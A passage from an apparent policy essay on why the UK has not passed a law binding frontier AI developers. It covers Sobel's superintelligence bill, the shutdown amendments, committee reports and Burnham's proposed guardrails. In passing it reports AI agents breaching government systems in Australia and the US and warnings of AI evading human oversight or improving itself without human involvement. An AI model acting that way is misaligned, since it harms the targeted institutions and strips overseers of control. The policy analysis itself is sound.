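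The security framing deserves little of the blame for this, however, because Sunak had used the same reasoning to justify a safety institute. In October 2023 he said that the government should not rely on companies "marking their own homework", but also that Britain would "not rush to regulate" a technology it did not yet understand. From the start, ministers treated testing as a way to learn about AI before deciding whether to legislate, and three years later they have still not decided.

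The narrower remit may have done more harm to the case for a law on algorithmic bias than to the case for one on cyber-attacks. AISI's work gives MPs good evidence for a law on cyber-attacks but almost none for one on bias. In a Commons debate in December 2025, Sarah Russell, a Labour MP and equality lawyer, said that she knew of no British court cases on the algorithmic bias she had described and doubted that the existing rules could deal with it. According to Parallel Parliament (2025), Narayan replied that he would look at any gaps in equality law, but that nobody had pointed one out to him. An institute that tested frontier models for discrimination might have pointed one out.

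### Security as an argument for a law

*AI regulation is becoming a question of national security*, a 2026 commentary in The Jakarta Post, predicts the opposite. It argues that once AI becomes a security matter, governments become more willing to restrict it despite the economic cost, and fewer people find voluntary commitments convincing. This is close to what Wæver and Buzan would expect.

Campaigners had understood this for some time. In January 2026 Lord Fairfax, a Conservative peer, opened a debate on controlling advanced AI by quoting the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, on "autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". In July the Labour MP Alex Sobel called superintelligence a "national security priority" in PoliticsHome and supported binding rules. He counted more than 125 parliamentarians in the campaign. In August Oliver Ritchie, who co-wrote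 the history of British regulation, made a more modest case in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. He conceded that Labour's 2024 promise had rested largely on what AI might one day do, but wrote that the justification was no longer hypothetical because Claude Mythos had since found thousands of previously unknown security flaws.

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. ControlAI, the campaign group behind the parliamentarians' appeal, drafted it. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that can cause "serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" by defeating the human authorities meant to control it, as lawyers explained on Mondaq (2026). It would ban developing, deploying and operating such systems and let the government monitor and restrict their "precursors", the resources needed to make them.

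Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked Burnham to back it, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. They described superintelligence as a "national and international security threat". ControlAI organised all of these appeals, so they show the reach of one campaign rather than agreement among independent groups.

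The government said the bill was not the right approach, but *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that it was "exploring" narrower action on national security risks. In the Copenhagen School's terms, Sobel made a securitising move, and his most important audience, the government, accepted the threat but not the remedy. In the Commons that month, Burnham himself acknowledged "risks to national security" from AI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

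The bill was due for its second reading, the first debate on a bill's general principles, on 13 November. MPs probably didn't debate it that day. Private members' bills often run out of time, and a debate six days later, led by the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake, was billed as the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*). Lake also made a security argument, citing AI agents that had breached government systems in Australia and the United States, and asked for binding rules on the most powerful systems. A backbench debate can put pressure on ministers but cannot make law.

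Some peers had meanwhile tried to add emergency powers to a bill that the government did support, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Their amendments would have let a minister order the shutdown of an AI system or data centre as a last resort if it threatened essential services, national security or human life. The Cabinet Office answered that Britain could not "simply turn AI off", because blocking a system at home would not stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere. This is a fair reason to doubt that shutdown powers would end the danger, but a weaker reason to reject them for systems running in British data centres.

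### The October plan

Narayan announced the government's own measures in a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, where he confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models again. He promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He also told developers to investigate unexpected behaviour and not to release any system whose risks they could not control, but no British law requires them to follow that advice.

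According to Infosecurity Magazine, the legal part of his plan was to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to help protect organisations from loss of control and AI-driven attacks, and to make sure that they identified, reported and reviewed serious incidents and near misses. Much of the rest involved the government using frontier AI to find weaknesses in its own systems. Narayan said that a central monitoring service had already cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. That improves defence, but it makes the government a more dependent customer of the companies it might want to regulate.

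The Ada Lovelace Institute found little commitment in the plan. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo, who leads the institute's work on British public policy, said ministers would only consider, explore or look at the proposals. She found "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Even the duty to report incidents might fall only on the "victims", the operators of essential services.

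Her last point matters most, because it exposes a weakness in the whole approach. The bill regulates organisations that attackers might harm. A hospital or water company would have to report a serious attack within 24 hours, but the developer whose agent carried it out might have no duty to tell anyone in Britain. The developer usually has better evidence because it holds the records of what its agent did. Victims also can't report an attack until they notice it. Neal Swaelens, who runs the software company Manifold Security, gave the example of OpenAI's agent in Australia, whose intrusion into a government portal took months to come to light.

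Seven weeks later 10 Downing Street named one amendment, which committed the government to review whether the new rules should cover government services. Ministers may still add others, but this one does not address loss of control or developers. Security language got AI into a bill that the government intended to pass, but because it was a cyber-defence bill, its duties fell on those defending against attacks.

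### Two committees and two arguments

Two parliamentary committees asked for much more, and neither based its case mainly on security. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a comprehensive AI bill, mandatory transparency and a single regulator with enforcement powers. Its chair, Sobel, had introduced his security bill six days earlier.

The committee was concerned about privacy, fair treatment and people's ability to challenge AI decisions, according to LBC's *UK 'ill-euipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI*. It found that the laws that might apply to AI focused on users, not designers, and that regulators had no power to test systems before release. These findings undermine Kyle's assurance that other bodies would deal with bias. The Equality and Human Rights Commission had told the committee of its concerns earlier in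 the year, and Holmes reported that the commission's budget had been frozen for more than a decade.

Later that autumn the Commons committee that shadows the enlarged business department published *Guardrails for Growth*. According to SCL, a British society of technology lawyers, the committee calculated from OECD estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. The committee argued that protection would give firms, especially smaller ones, the confidence to adopt AI, and that Britain could export its expertise in checking AI systems. Kyle had also argued that trust would lead to adoption and adoption to growth, but the committee used this argument to call for a law.

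Committee members listed ten weaknesses in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of legal powers to inspect models or halt unsafe development and the lack of independent checks on developers' safety claims. They proposed an AI Safety and Security Bill and a regulator, separate from AISI, that could require independent verification, pause risky training, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and ministers answerable to Parliament would decide how much risk the country should accept. This division of labour could supply the public threshold that Khlaaf and Myers West found missing from AI testing.

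The £400 billion figure gives the proposal only limited support. It estimates what AI might add to the economy, and the committee would need a separate estimate of how much of that depends on regulation. If strict rules increased adoption by hospitals and small firms but led American companies to delay releasing their models in Britain, the net effect could be positive or negative. Still, the report shows that the growth framing does not lead inevitably to weak rules. Ministers and committee members started from the same premise but disagreed about whether companies or customers needed reassuring.

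The committee wanted its bill in the next parliamentary session. The next King's Speech is unlikely before late 2027, so even a government that accepted the report in full might not introduce the bill for another year.

### What the public wanted

Holmes and others have also argued that growth-first policy is out of step with public opinion. He wrote that 89 per cent of people the Ada Lovelace Institute polled on the question supported an independent regulator. In June 2026 a speaker in the Lords quoted the institute's judgement that the government was "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The next month the peer who asked about Australia said that nine in ten of the public wanted mandatory standards.

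These look like three references to the same research, not three separate findings. None of the three speakers or writers gave the survey's sample size, date or question wording. Someone could also easily want an independent regulator without mandatory standards, or the reverse.

If the sample was representative, a figure near 90 per cent is too high for sampling error to explain the majority. But it does not show that the public rejected the government's priorities. Most people will agree that an independent body should watch over a powerful technology. To test support for the growth-first policy, a pollster would have to ask whether respondents would accept slower access to new AI tools, or less investment in Britain, in return for stricter rules. Separate questions about hacking, discrimination and job losses would also help, since people may want strict rules on some of these and not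 others. The polling cited in Parliament suggests that ministers would face little public opposition to a regulator, but it does not show how many voters would give up any growth to have one.

### The letter of 29 November

AISI's directors gave Burnham their own assessment in a letter on 29 November, which he asked them to publish the next day. They wrote that the prospect of AI systems improving themselves without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", The Straits Times reported. They saw "no reliable evidence" that existing safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. In the quoted passages, the directors assess the danger but don't ask for a law, which is consistent with the Institute's usual practice of leaving policy to ministers.

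Burnham proposed four "guardrails". People should be able to detect when an AI system goes wrong and intervene. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should check how developers manage the risks. AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it. He wanted the G20 to adopt them in a "Manchester Compact" at a summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* (2026). AISI would publish proposed technical standards before the summit.

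A British statute could impose the second and third guardrails on companies that sell their models in Britain, without waiting for the G20. Burnham only asked the companies to be transparent. He told MPs that the world could not wait for the summit, yet he offered no domestic rules for developers in the meantime. *Guardrails for Growth* had warned that the search for an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home. The international route also depends on the United States, and Trump had said in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (WSOC-TV, 2026).

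Some of the companies might have accepted rules. In November Anthropic's Amodei published proposals for AI legislation that included risk assessments, testing, auditing and independent evaluators. He may have expected rules that suited his company. Even so, his essay weakens the idea that ministers would have lost Anthropic's goodwill by passing a law. In ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, said the government should consider making transparency a condition of operating in Britain.

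| Proposal | Main argument | New duties on AI developers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law promised in 2024 | Public safety, with certainty for business | Yes | No draft published |
| Sobel's superintelligence bill | National security | Yes, a ban | Government opposed |
| Peers' shutdown amendments | Protection of essential services | Yes, in emergencies | Government opposed |
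| AI bill sought by the human rights committee | Privacy and other rights | Yes | A recommendation only |
| AI Safety and Security Bill sought by the business committee | Growth through trust | Yes | A recommendation only |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Defence against attacks | None announced | Government promised to pass it |
| Manchester Compact | Human control of AI | Not yet known | Planned for November 2027 |

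The government backed only one of the domestic bills, the one with no announced duties on AI developers. Ministers adopted none of the other proposals, whose supporters argued from security, rights and growth. The choice of argument seems to have mattered less than whether a proposal would bind the companies.

It is harder to say whether Burnham listened to AISI because of its security framing. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times's view that AI seemed "largely peripheral" to him when he took office in July. Tom Ough, writing for UnHerd, thought it had taken a cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions as well as the letter to get him "truly exercised". The attack had forced the department to take services offline the week before, and Burnham told MPs that the attackers had used AI tools. According to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru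 MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*, he also told them that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. A prime minister facing such attacks would naturally listen to a body that presents itself as a security institute.

Security work also gave AISI something it could measure. ITPro traced Burnham's warning to AISI's tests of the length of cyber tasks that AI could complete on its own, which was doubling at ever shorter intervals. A trend like this is easier to explain to a prime minister than a general worry about loss of control.

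Yet the letter was mainly about loss of control, which DSIT had left off its list of dangers when it announced the institute's new name. The institute could have written it under its old name, and its 2023 founding document already covered the cyber tests that supported it. Burnham's reaction also closely resembled Sunak's. In 2023 the heads of three AI companies warned Sunak of extreme risks, and he answered with an international summit and declined to legislate quickly. In 2026 the institute warned Burnham, and he planned a summit and asked companies to cooperate. Neither the safety framing nor the security framing had yet produced a law binding the developers.
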